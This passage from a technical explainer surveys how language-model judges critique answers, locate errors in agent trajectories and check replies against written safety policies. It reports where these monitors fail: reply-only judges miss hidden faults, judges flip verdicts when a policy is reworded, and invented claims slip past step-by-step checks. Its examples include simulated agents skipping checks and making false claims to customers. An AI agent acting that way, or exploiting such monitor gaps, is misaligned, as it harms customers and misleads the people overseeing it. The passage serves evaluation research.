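where y₀ is the original answer, yⱼ is a revision, and PS is 1 if a judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. If three of five revisions are better, one ties and one is worse, the utility is 3.5/5 = 0.7. The team generated four critiques of each answer and five revisions for each critique, and had the judge compare every revision with the original in both orders. Training then made high-utility critiques more likely.

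For comparison, the team trained other critics on critiques that a judge had preferred when reading them. The table shows the average accuracy of five Llama models on two mathematics benchmarks after they revised their answers. The critic in the last three rows was Llama-3-8B.

| Feedback | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, no revision | 17.1% | 42.1% |
| Revision without a critic | 22.9% | 54.4% |
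| Untrained critic | 25.4% | 58.1% |
| Critic trained on preferred critiques | 21.9% | 60.8% |
| Critic trained on utility | 32.3% | 71.0% |

This is stronger evidence than a judge's preferences, which may reflect length or style, because the answers were checked against answer keys. Training on utility helped on both benchmarks, while training on preferred critiques helped on one and hurt on the other. But revising without a critic accounts for 12 of the 29 points gained on GSM8K.

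People's opinions of critiques were also a poor guide to the quality of the revisions. Yu and colleagues asked people to compare their trained critic with an untrained one almost nine times its size and with one trained on preferred critiques, using 200 answers. When people compared the critiques, Yu's critic won by 50.5 percentage points (wins minus losses) against the untrained critic, but by only 8.5 against the other. When people compared the resulting revisions, the margins were 19.5 and 20.5 points. The critic trained on preferred critiques wrote critiques that people liked much more than the untrained critic's, but the two led to revisions of about the same quality.

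A critic can also get much better at giving verdicts without giving more useful feedback. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 example critiques with correct verdicts. The model's accuracy at judging solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the share of problems solved after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Many of the critiques reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, and their advice was often vague or merely repeated the problem's requirements.

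The team then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Rewarding correct verdicts raised the share of problems solved after revision to 18.5%, and a further stage that also rewarded successful revisions raised it to 21.2%. Some of the last gain may come from the additional training. For a stronger model, the further stage made little difference on two of three benchmarks.

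Rewarding the final result can still give credit to a critique that did nothing to improve it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance. Kim and colleagues have a judge read the original, the critique and the revision, and check whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it and whether that part of the text improved. The critic trained this way produced the 2.78-point improvement on WritingBench. Rewarding critics only for better revisions produced an improvement of 2.11 points, and rewarding them only for good-looking critiques produced one of 1.90.

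The approach also works for agents, where success is easier to check. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trained a small critic to advise Qwen3-4B. Success rose from 22% to 47% on questions that require combining several passages, and from 24% to 50% on simulated household tasks. The critic beat untrained critics on both tasks. It also helped a version of Qwen3-4B already trained on the questions, raising success from 50% to 64%.

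### Separating the reason from the suggestion

*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to write the reason for a score and the suggested change as separate items. The system first writes a rubric for each answer. For each rubric item, it gives a score from 0 to 5, a reason, a suggestion and a revised answer. The suggestion must name an edit and its content, such as adding a step before the conclusion that applies a particular constraint.

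The version built on Qwen2.5-7B improved 73.2% of answers, left 20.1% unchanged and made 6.7% worse. Before training, the same model improved 69.5% and made 10.8% worse. Ministral 3, a 14-billion-parameter model without this training, improved 73.8%, so the main benefit of the training seems to be that it lets a small model match a larger one.

Training had a much larger effect on how closely the suggestions matched GPT-5's reference suggestions, raising the F1 score for overlap from 0.48 to 0.73. Ministral 3 scored only 0.56 but improved slightly more answers, so similarity to a reference is a poor substitute for the revision test. GPT-5 also graded the revisions, which may have favoured a system trained on GPT-5's examples. It graded each revision on one rubric item at a time, and an edit that fixes one item could make the answer worse on another.

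Du and colleagues also trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that left out parts of the output. The full version improved 73.5% of answers, compared with 60.5% without the reason, 61.6% without the suggestion and 62.4% when the model only rewrote the answer. But leaving out the reason hardly affected the scores, whose correlation with the reference scores fell from 0.94 to 0.93.

### Feedback on essays

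Results so far suggest that ratings of a critique's text poorly predict its usefulness, but that a judge trained for the purpose can do better. FeedEval uses three small models to rate feedback on student essays. One checks whether the feedback refers to specific parts of the essay, another whether it gives advice the student can act on, and the third whether it fits the rubric's description of the essay's level.

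For each quality, Chu and colleagues had education experts choose the better of two pieces of feedback. FeedEval made the same choice as the experts on 82% to 86% of pairs, while GPT-5.1 with its best prompt did so on 62% to 75%. However, the model that performs the rubric check is given the feedback and the rubric but not the essay, so feedback that describes the right level but mentions a fault the essay doesn't have could pass.

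The team then generated eight pieces of feedback for each essay and kept the ones FeedEval rated highest and lowest. A small language model, standing in for a student, revised 300 essays with each kind. Experts preferred the revision based on the highly rated feedback 70.3% of the time. The advantage over typical feedback is probably smaller, because this test compared only the highest-rated and lowest-rated of the eight. When GPT-5.1 chose the best and worst feedback instead, the feedback it chose as best did not consistently lead to larger improvements.

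Real students may also ignore advice that a model would follow. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) studied researchers who received AI feedback on their reviews of conference papers. Many intended to revise but didn't, and those who made no changes often called the feedback too generic. When reviewers did revise, they usually added detail or clarified the wording without changing their judgment of the paper.

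## Finding and locating errors

A critique helps someone revise an answer, while an error report may be used only to hold back a bad answer or show a developer where an AI agent went wrong. An agent works in steps, and its trajectory is the full record of its actions and their results. Suppose the shop's refund agent should look up the order, read the refund policy, check that the order qualifies, issue the refund and reply. In one run, it skips the check and refunds a kettle that arrived 40 days ago. A judge could report this error at five levels of detail.

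| Output | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Error or none | "Error" | Filtering out runs that need a person's attention |
| First wrong step | "Step 3" | Rolling the agent back to the end of step 2 to try again |
| Exact passage | "Issue refund: order 4471, full price" | Correcting the fault without rereading the whole step |
| Type | "Skipped check" | Diagnosing which faults the agent makes most often |
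| Severity | "High: the shop has paid money it did not owe" | Deciding what to fix first |

Each level adds another way to be wrong, so a developer has to test each output that the system will use. Rolling back works only if the shop can still cancel the refund.

Some judges look for every error and others only for the first. *MPBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning over text and images, treats these as separate tasks. Someone correcting a document needs to know all the errors, but the first is enough for someone who only wants to return to the point before anything went wrong. The first error is also easier to define. If a solution wrongly calculates x = 2 and then does correct algebra with that value, people can reasonably disagree about whether the later steps are wrong.

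### Faults that leave the result intact

If the kettle had arrived 10 days ago, an agent that didn't check whether the order qualified would have issued the same refund and sent the same reply as an agent that did. A judge that saw only the reply would find no error. The skipped check doesn't harm this customer, but the same agent will also skip it when an order doesn't qualify.

Checking only the final answer to a math problem can miss errors in the steps that led to it. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts read step-by-step solutions written by 12 open models. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on primary-school problems, and 51.8% did on the hardest set, which was at olympiad level.

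### Measuring detection and location

In this section, "faulty" is the positive class, so sensitivity is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of clean runs that it does not flag.

Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 requests and makes a mistake in 5% of them. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

| | Faulty | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
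| **Flagged** | 45 | 47.5 | 92.5 |
| **Not flagged** | 5 | 902.5 | 907.5 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The judge catches 45 of the 50 faults but also raises about 48 false alarms, so only 49% of its alarms are right. There are so many clean runs that a small error rate on them produces about as many alarms as the real faults do. Catching every fault would raise this share only to 51%, but correctly passing 99% of clean runs (a specificity of 0.99) would raise it to 83%. If half of the runs were faulty, as in many test sets, 95% of the same judge's alarms would be right. Developers therefore need to recalculate this share for the fault rate in real use.

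Whether 49% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If a member of staff reviews the flagged runs, reading 93 to find 45 faults is still much less work than reading all 1,000. But automatically cancelling all 93 refunds would be a bad idea, because about half the alarms are false.

**Exact-step accuracy** is the share of faulty runs in which the judge identifies the right step. Suppose a judge detects 45 of 50 faulty runs, and identifies the exact step in 30 of them, a neighbouring step in 9 and a more distant step in 6. Its exact-step accuracy is 30/45 = 67% for detected faults and 30/50 = 60% for all faults. **Within-one-step accuracy** also counts neighbouring steps as correct, which gives 39/50 = 78% for all faults.

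The looser measure suits a person reading the log, who will probably notice an error one line away. It suits an automatic rollback less well, because if the judge names a step that is too late, the agent restarts with the error still in place. A step that is too early makes the agent repeat some good work, so early and late misses are worth counting separately.

**Recall by error type** is sensitivity calculated separately for each kind of fault. The shop's overall sensitivity of 90% (45 of 50 faults caught) could combine 100% for wrong amounts (40 of 40) with only 50% for skipped checks (5 of 10).

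### ProcessBench and its successors

ProcessBench, which the Qwen team released in 2024, contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, each with a label on which at least three experts agreed. The judge returns the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds no error. The score is

F1 = 2 × A_faulty × A_correct / (A_faulty + A_correct),

where A_faulty is the exact-step accuracy on faulty solutions and A_correct is the share of correct solutions that the judge passes. This is a harmonic mean, like the F1 described earlier, but of two accuracies instead of precision and recall, so a judge can't score well by passing everything. In results that Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, set out, Qwen2.5-Math-72B passed 96.3% of the correct solutions in the hardest set but located only 19.0% of the errors. Its F1 was 31.7, whereas the ordinary average would be 57.7.

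In 2024, GPT-4o averaged 61.9 across the four sets of problems, and the reasoning model o1-mini averaged 87.9. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with extended reasoning off and on. Gemini-3.8-flash scored 83.4 with it off and 84.4 with it on, and GPT-5.5 scored 72.7 and 80.1. A 14-billion-parameter judge that Zhang and colleagues trained for the task scored 75.8.

None of these beats o1-mini, but the scores come from different experiments, so they don't show that judges have got worse. The labels may also limit how high a score can go. Experts often struggled to agree on where the harder solutions first went wrong, and Zheng's team discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few experts agreed. Even among the faulty solutions the team kept from the hardest set, the first three experts agreed on only 48%.

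Judges do much worse outside mathematics. Sun and colleagues collected 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems and had people mark the first wrong step. With extended reasoning, Gemini-3.8-flash averaged 64.4 and GPT-5.5 averaged 58.9.

The two models also made different mistakes. With extended reasoning off, GPT-5.5 named a step before the real error in 41.7% of faulty solutions and missed the error in 18.1%. For Gemini-3.8-flash, the two rates were almost equal, at 24.3% and 24.4%. GPT-5.5's miss rate ranged from 10.8% for errors that contradicted the facts in the problem to 43.2% for calculation errors, though ordinary code could check much of the arithmetic.

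Locating errors is also harder than detecting them in advanced mathematics. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), people spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent competition problems. A step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as wrong. GPT-5, the best of 29 judges, scored 89.5 on detecting whether a solution contained any error and 69.7 on identifying the first one, using the same kind of F1. Many of the weaker judges marked nearly every step correct. Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5 on identifying the first error.

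### Reading the reply or checking every step

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how much a judge misses when it sees only an agent's final reply. The test used a simulated customer-support desk with a written refund procedure and a scripted agent that always follows it. A program created faulty runs by changing one step in the agent's correct runs and replaying the rest, so each faulty run had a clean original and a known fault location. The test set had 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault.

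Four of the six error types left the reply unchanged: calling the wrong tool, looking up an invented product code, skipping the eligibility check, and refunding an unauthorised amount. In the other two, the agent stopped early or added an invented promise to its reply.

Mohammadi tested two judges that ran on Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model. One received the customer's request and the reply. The other received every step, with instructions to check each one. Mohammadi also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a majority vote over three runs of the step-by-step judge, and a program with eight fixed rules.

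| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only, 14B | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Every step, 14B | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| Every step, 14B, vote of three | 84% | 1% | +0.81 |
| Every step, 8B | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |
| Eight fixed rules | 67% | 0% | +0.60 |

The last column is the share of faulty runs the judge flagged minus the share of their clean originals it flagged. This difference shows that the 8B judge is poor at telling faulty runs from clean ones. It has the highest sensitivity in the table only because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

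The reply-only judge could not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones when the fault left the reply unchanged, because its prompt was identical in both cases. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs across the four fault types of this kind, but it flagged the clean originals equally often, so the paired difference was zero for every type. When Mohammadi reran the test two months later on newer software, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of these faulty runs, although neither the model nor the prompt had changed.

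The step-by-step judge flagged all 200 of these faults but was less reliable at finding faults in the reply itself. It caught an apology that promised a voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three invented promises only once in 42 runs. One reply told the customer that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no cancellation appeared in the run. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and reported no fault with a stated confidence of 0.92. A developer might therefore need to check the reply against the record separately.

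The two judges differed in their instructions as well as in what they could see, so Mohammadi also gave the model every step but asked it to judge only the reply. On the faults that left the reply unchanged, the paired difference was +0.69, compared with +1.00 when the model was told to check each step. The model needed to see the steps to detect these faults, and instructions to check them helped further.

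The step-by-step judge located 72% of the 300 faults. When it detected a fault in a step the agent had carried out, it named the right step every time (209 of 209). It did worse when the agent stopped early, because the fault was then an action missing from the record. It was less reliable about fault types, mislabelling 29% of the faults it caught. For example, it found all 50 invented product codes but labelled 35 of them as wrong-tool errors.

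The judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, a false-alarm rate of 3.6% would mean that only 55% of the judge's alarms were right. For the reply-only judge, only 9% of alarms would be right.

The inserted faults are quite artificial. Each is a single change to a perfect run, whereas one mistake by a real agent often leads to others, and the six types are equally common by design. In 75 of the runs, the reply stated the correct refund although the agent had paid a different amount, which gave the step-by-step judge an extra clue. To see what real faults look like, Mohammadi had Qwen2.5-14B act as the agent in 60 runs. The rule-based program and an outcome check found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped early. The step-by-step judge flagged 6 of the 13, compared with 44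 of the 50 early stops inserted by the program. The reply-only judge flagged 11, but also 18 of the 47 runs that had passed the checks. Thirteen runs are too few for a firm estimate, but they suggest the step-by-step judge's 86% would not hold in real use.

### Locating a fault so that the agent can go back

A judge that runs while the agent is working can stop it before a mistake spreads. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to do this in *TrajAD*. At regular intervals, the judge reads the trajectory so far and labels it "normal" or "anomaly". If it finds an anomaly, it also identifies the first wrong step, so the agent can return to the point just before that step instead of restarting the task.

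The training data came from about 32,000 good trajectories in areas such as coding, web browsing and household tasks. For each one, the team inserted a fault at a chosen step and had a language model write the rest of the run as if the agent hadn't noticed. The faults included wrong actions, pointless detours and carrying on after the task was finished or had become impossible. People who reviewed 500 examples agreed with the automatic label for the faulty step 94.5% of the time.

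| Judge | Detection (macro-F1) | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 70.4 | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 67.9 | 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, untrained | 64.2 | 9.1% |
| TrajAD | 81.8 | 53.8% |

The judge located an error correctly only if it gave the right step and described the fault in words that overlapped with the reference description. Liu and colleagues added the wording requirement because models could reach about 71.5% on step numbers alone, often by guessing. The requirement may also lower the untrained models' scores, since they had never seen how the references were worded.

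The ability to locate errors transferred less well to new tasks than the ability to detect them. A version trained without household tasks detected errors in them almost as well as the full version (83.1 against 83.8), but its location score was 38.3%, compared with 52.5% for the full version. The main experiments didn't test whether rolling back to the predicted step helps an agent finish more tasks.

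Judging an unfinished run is also harder than judging a complete one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on mathematics, a judge that couldn't see the later steps blamed the wrong step in 37.6% of cases, and showing it those steps reduced this to 15.7%. Most of the improvement came from odd-looking detours that turned out to be useful. A judge that has to decide mid-run whether to roll back can't see how a detour will end.

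### The error that caused the failure

A long run can contain many mistakes that don't affect the outcome. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls any wrong step a local error. An error is decisive if correcting it and then continuing correctly would have turned the failure into a success. The earliest decisive error is called the critical error.

Three people marked the local errors in 50 failed runs, and a step counted only if all three marked it. They found 381, nearly eight per run. Of the 331 that were not critical, the agent later repaired 61.9%. Another 31.4% persisted to the end, and the remaining 6.6% were never repaired but affected nothing later. A judge that returned the first mistake would often point a developer to one that the agent later fixed.

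In one run, a customer wanted to change a flight booking and upgrade it for no more than $200. At step 13 the agent left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25 it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's policy required the same cabin for the whole booking. It then tried several payment methods, which all failed, and passed the customer to a person. The critical error was at step 25, because correcting the insurance fee would not have made the upgrade possible, and the payment errors happened only because the agent was already attempting an upgrade that the policy ruled out.

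People also have trouble identifying local errors. The three annotators had to cite evidence for every error, yet they agreed only moderately on which steps were wrong, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.538. A judge that disagrees with one person's list of errors may therefore be no worse than a second person. The annotators agreed even less on what became of each error, with a kappa of 0.378, so severity labels based on an error's later effects may be unreliable.

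Agreement on the critical step was much higher, with a kappa of 0.91 for customer-service runs and 0.67 for long coding runs. Those annotators had more help, including details of why the run had failed and three models' suggested answers. The coding figure also leaves out the 24 of 110 runs in which no two annotators chose the same step.

Language models were far less accurate at finding the critical step when they were given only the failed run. Gemini-3.1-Pro, the best of seven models given a simple prompt, identified the exact step in 52.5% of the customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 17.4% of the coding runs, which averaged 120. TRAJDEBUG collects errors for which it can quote evidence, then checks whether the agent repaired each one, and chooses the critical error mainly from those that still mattered at the end. Built on an open Qwen3 model, it reached 52.8% on the customer-service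 runs and 24.4% on the coding runs, compared with 42.8% and 17.4% for the same model with the simple prompt.

The team then gave an agent these diagnoses and had it repeat the tasks. Its average success rate over three sets of tasks rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. Diagnoses from the simple prompt raised it to 87.3%, so locating errors more accurately added little. Some of the improvement might have come from just trying again, because the team didn't test a second attempt without a diagnosis.

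### A fixed list of error codes

A developer can compare the faults of different agents only if the judge uses the same names for them every time. *CocoaBench* (2026), a benchmark of 153 digital tasks that combine searching, coding and looking at images, provides a list of nine fault codes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned these codes to 712 failed runs by six models.

| Class | Codes | Share of all codes assigned |
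|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and planning | Incorrect reasoning, imprecision, format error | 54% |
| Tools and execution | Infinite loop, anti-bot barrier, invented tool result | 17% |
| Visual grounding | Missed visual detail, missing visual knowledge, failure to look at the rendered page | 29% |

The judge received the task, the expected answer, a summary of the run and a shortened text record of the agent's steps. It had to reply with only the codes, separated by commas, which a program can count without interpreting prose. A run could have several codes, so the shares in the table are not shares of runs.

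The judge was instructed to include a code even if it matched only partly, which reduces missed faults but produces more false labels. If no code fitted, the judge could write "OTHER" and a short phrase, and it did so in fewer than 0.5% of runs. This is weak evidence that the list of codes is complete, because the prompt allowed "OTHER" only as a last resort.

The visual codes are the most doubtful, because the judge never saw the screenshots. It had to infer from the text that an agent had misread an image, and a wrong number in an answer could come from either a misreading or a miscalculation. The benchmark's team reports no human check of the codes. The judge, Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the six models whose failures it classified. The shares can suggest where to look first, but a developer should read some of the runs behind a code before using it to justify rebuilding part of an agent.

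## Checking compliance with a written policy

When a judge checks compliance, a written policy defines the correct verdict, whereas people who check a judge's quality scores can reasonably disagree about what makes an answer good. Answer A, which promised the shop's customer a 60-day refund period, violates a policy that allows 30 days, but it would comply if the shop changed its limit to 60 days.

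The accuracy of the labels therefore depends partly on the policy's wording. A wrong label may mean that the judge misread the rule, or that the rule doesn't express what its author meant. Suppose the policy allows refunds "within a month". A judge that passes a reply promising 31 days has read it reasonably, even if the manager had 30 days in mind. The shop needs to clarify the rule, since a better judge wouldn't solve the problem. People who label replies to test the judge also have to work from the written policy, since the shop's usual practice may differ from it.

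### Fixed categories and supplied policies

A developer can train a policy into a model or include the policy with each request. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional approach, in which people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe and a classifier learns to tell them apart. The classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from the examples. Such classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but developers have to retrain them when the policy changes.

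Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, is a language model, but OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) lists it among models with built-in definitions of unsafe content and fixed categories. Harm categories such as violence and hate speech don't cover a wrong refund period, so answer A would pass.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The model reads a policy and a text together, reasons about them and returns a label. If the shop extended its refund period to 45 days, it would only have to edit the policy. OpenAI recommends this approach when risks change quickly, when rules are subtle, or when developers have few labelled examples or need explanations more than speed.

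Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) scores models on how closely they follow supplied criteria. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.045, GPT-5.4 scored 0.777, and Zentropi's own model, CoPE-B-S1, scored 0.766. A company's benchmark is weak evidence about its own product, but Llama Guard 4's very low score is consistent with its use of fixed categories. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.516, so a capable general model may be poor at applying someone else's definitions.

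### Writing the policy prompt

OpenAI's guide divides a policy prompt into four parts. The shop could use them for two rules, R1 on refund terms and R2 on the manufacturer's warranty.

| Part | Purpose | Refund policy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What the model must do and how it must answer | "Check the reply against R1 and R2. Answer only in the format below." |
| Definitions | What the key terms mean | "Refund period: 30 days from delivery. Refusal: a reply that turns down a refund." |
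| Criteria | What violates the policy and what does not | "R1: a reply violates the policy if it states or implies a different refund period. R2: a refusal violates the policy if it does not mention the warranty. Replies that do neither comply." |
| Examples | Short labelled cases near the boundary | "'You have 31 days to return it': violates R1. 'You have 30 days to return it': complies." |

The guide's template calls for four to six examples, including some that comply. The guide also advises against words like "generally" and "usually". If the policy said that refunds "usually" end after 30 days, the judge would have to guess the exceptions. A reply can break two rules at once, so the policy should say which one takes precedence.

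In OpenAI's early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best, although the model gave reasonable results with about 10,000. The guide also suggests testing a draft policy on sample content before adopting it. The shop could test its draft on last month's replies. If a definition were too broad, the model would flag many unexpected violations.

Writing a policy can be harder than running the model that checks compliance with it. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) reports that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, and the resulting rules can leave gaps or block too much. OpenAI therefore published policy prompts that developers can adapt, covering six risks to teenagers, including dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals.

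### Three outputs and a route to human review

The guide describes three output formats. For answer A, they would look like this:

| Format | Output | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Bare label | `1` | Blocking a reply quickly |
| Label and rule | `{"violation": 1, "policy_category": "R1"}` | Counting breaches of each rule |
| Label, rule and rationale | `{"violation": 1, "policy_category": "R1", "rule_ids": ["R1"], "confidence": "high", "rationale": "The reply gives a 60-day limit, but the policy allows 30 days."}` | Helping a person check the decision |

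Answer B, the curt refusal, would also get a bare 1, because it doesn't mention the warranty. With the rule number, the shop could tell that it should block answer A, which makes a false promise, but only add a sentence about the warranty to answer B.

According to the guide, asking for a rationale makes the model reason more carefully. But OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented content that doesn't reflect the policy. Staff who rely on a rationale should therefore check it against the rule.

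The guide recommends sending ambiguous cases to manual review. Suppose a kettle breaks after 40 days and the chatbot offers a refund. The shop's policy covers returns of unwanted goods but doesn't mention faulty ones, for which the law may require a refund. The shop could add a criterion: "If the customer reports a fault, return 'review'." If the format allows only 0 or 1, the shop would need to add a third label. It should also track how many replies get that label, because a judge could avoid all mistakes by sending every reply to staff, but that would save no work.

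### Several policies at once

To test gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI put several policies in a single prompt. The model got credit for a text only if its labels were right under all of them.

| Model | Texts with every label right |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal model | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the policy training | 32.5% |
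| gpt-oss-20b, without the policy training | 32.1% |

A judge can score low on this measure even when its individual labels are fairly accurate. If it is right 90% of the time on each of five policies, and its errors are independent, all five labels are right only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used. With independent errors, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy per policy if there were five policies, and 93% if there were ten.

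The measure is also stricter than some uses require. If the judge decided that answer A broke R2 instead of R1, both labels would be wrong, but the shop would still block the answer.

The table gives good evidence that training on policies helped, since gpt-oss-safeguard-120b beat the model it was built from by almost 14 points. Its 3-point lead over gpt-5-thinking is less convincing, because OpenAI gives no sample size and which model scored higher depended on the test. On a moderation data set from 2022, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had the higher F1 (82.9% against 79.8%), but on ToxicChat, a set of user messages to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking did better (81.0% against 79.3%).

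Adding policies to a prompt also makes the labels slightly less accurate, according to the guide. A developer could check one policy per prompt instead, but this would take more calls.

### When a trained classifier is better

OpenAI states two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than the model, so training one may be worth the effort for a complex risk. Running gpt-oss-safeguard on everything users post on a large platform also takes too much time and computing power.

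OpenAI reduces the computing power its Safety Reasoner needs by first running small, fast classifiers that rarely miss relevant content, then sending the reasoner only the content they select. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. The reasoner also can't catch violations that the classifiers miss. If the classifiers select 95% of violations and the reasoner catches 90% of those, the system catches about 86% of all violations.

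Several models from 2026 are designed to read a supplied policy at lower cost. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) describes a model with downloadable weights that answers many policy questions in one pass, so extra questions add little to the cost. PolicyLM-1.7B, from the company Musubi, scores a text from 0 to 1 on several categories at once. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes it as fast enough for live chat. The shop could send texts with mid-range scores to staff, but it would first have to check where in the score range its judge tends to make mistakes.

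### Rewording the policy

A judge should give the same labels under two policies that mean the same thing. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this on judges that read the record of an AI agent's actions and label it safe or unsafe. They drew 500 records from two safety benchmarks, ASSEBench and R-Judge, and wrote a policy with six rules, including one against sharing user data without authorisation. They then changed the policy while keeping the records the same.

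| Change to the policy | Example | What a good judge should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | Active to passive voice | Keep its verdict |
| Synonyms | "must not" to "is prohibited from" | Keep its verdict |
| Position of exceptions | From inside a rule to the front | Keep its verdict |
| Strict to lenient | "any violation" to "clear and significant violations" | Change some verdicts from unsafe to safe |

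Two further rewrites changed the meaning slightly. One softened "must not" to "should avoid", and the other described safe behaviour first. For the three equivalent rewrites, three annotators had to agree that each new version kept the same force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default verdict and threshold. The annotators accepted 97% on the first attempt, and the team regenerated the rest until they passed.

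This is a careful check, but some of the equivalences are debatable. The paper's example of a synonym rewrite changes "private information" to "confidential data" and "authorization" to "consent", and a lawyer might see a difference in both pairs.

To allow for variation between runs, the team ran each original prompt three times at a temperature of zero, measured how often two identical runs disagreed, and subtracted this noise:

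excess flips = flips after a rewrite − flips between identical runs.

| Judge | Flips between identical runs | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Flips, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
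| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Equivalent rewrites had a statistically significant effect on Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini. The Gemini figure excludes replies that the team's software couldn't parse. Counting those as flips would raise it to 26.6%.

In one case, an agent had republished public-health material, and people had labelled the record safe under both strict and lenient standards. DeepSeek labelled it safe in all three runs with the original policy and again with the passive version. It labelled the record unsafe with the synonym version and with the version that put the exceptions first, because the agent hadn't verified that it was authorised to use the material.

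Weng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength" and can't tell them apart. For every judge, switching from the strict to the lenient policy flipped at least three times as many verdicts as any single equivalent rewrite, even before subtracting noise. All but one of the 516 flips went from unsafe to safe, as expected. Still, if wording alone changes 4% of verdicts, a developer shouldn't read much into a 2-point difference between agents judged under differently worded policies.

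The strict-to-lenient test may overrate the judges, because it counts verdicts that change in the right direction but doesn't measure whether too many change. Each ASSEBench record has two human labels, one strict and one lenient, and the study treats a case as clear if they match. The first four judges in the table still changed their verdicts on 30% to 68% of the clear cases. Some of these changes may be legitimate, since the study's policies differed from those the human labellers used. But the strict policy also included an instruction to choose "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient policy included one to lean towards "safe", so the judges may have followed those instructions too readily.

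### Testing the "unreasonable" flips

In the first four judges, equivalent rewrites caused excess flips of 2.7% to 6.5% on clear cases, about as many as on ambiguous ones, where people's strict and lenient labels differ. Some instability is understandable in ambiguous cases, but ambiguity doesn't explain the effect of wording.

The paper also reports what share of all flips across the five rewrites were "unreasonable", meaning that they occurred on clear cases after an equivalent rewrite. The share was 18% to 43% for the first four judges and 31% for GPT-5.6-sol, which, according to the paper, suggests that the problem persists in a stronger model.

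That conclusion doesn't follow for GPT-5.6-sol. Its verdicts changed slightly less often after equivalent rewrites than between identical runs, so there is no evidence that the wording caused its flips. The 31% still includes random flips, which also fall on clear cases. If GPT-5.6-sol's cases were divided like those of Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, two-thirds of those with ambiguity labels were clear. Three of the five rewrites were equivalent, so evenly scattered flips would count as unreasonable 2/3 × 3/5 = 40% of the time, more than the observed 31%.

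The same problem affects the paper's overall score, which is

1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess flips + 0.3 × share of strict-to-lenient flips in the wrong direction + 0.3 × share of unreasonable flips),

with negative excess flips and negative totals set to zero. GPT-5.6-sol loses nothing on the first two terms. The third alone reduces its score to 0.54, which the paper labels "fragile". Because that term is a share of flips, a judge that flipped only once in 1,000 verdicts, on a clear case after an equivalent rewrite, would score 0.

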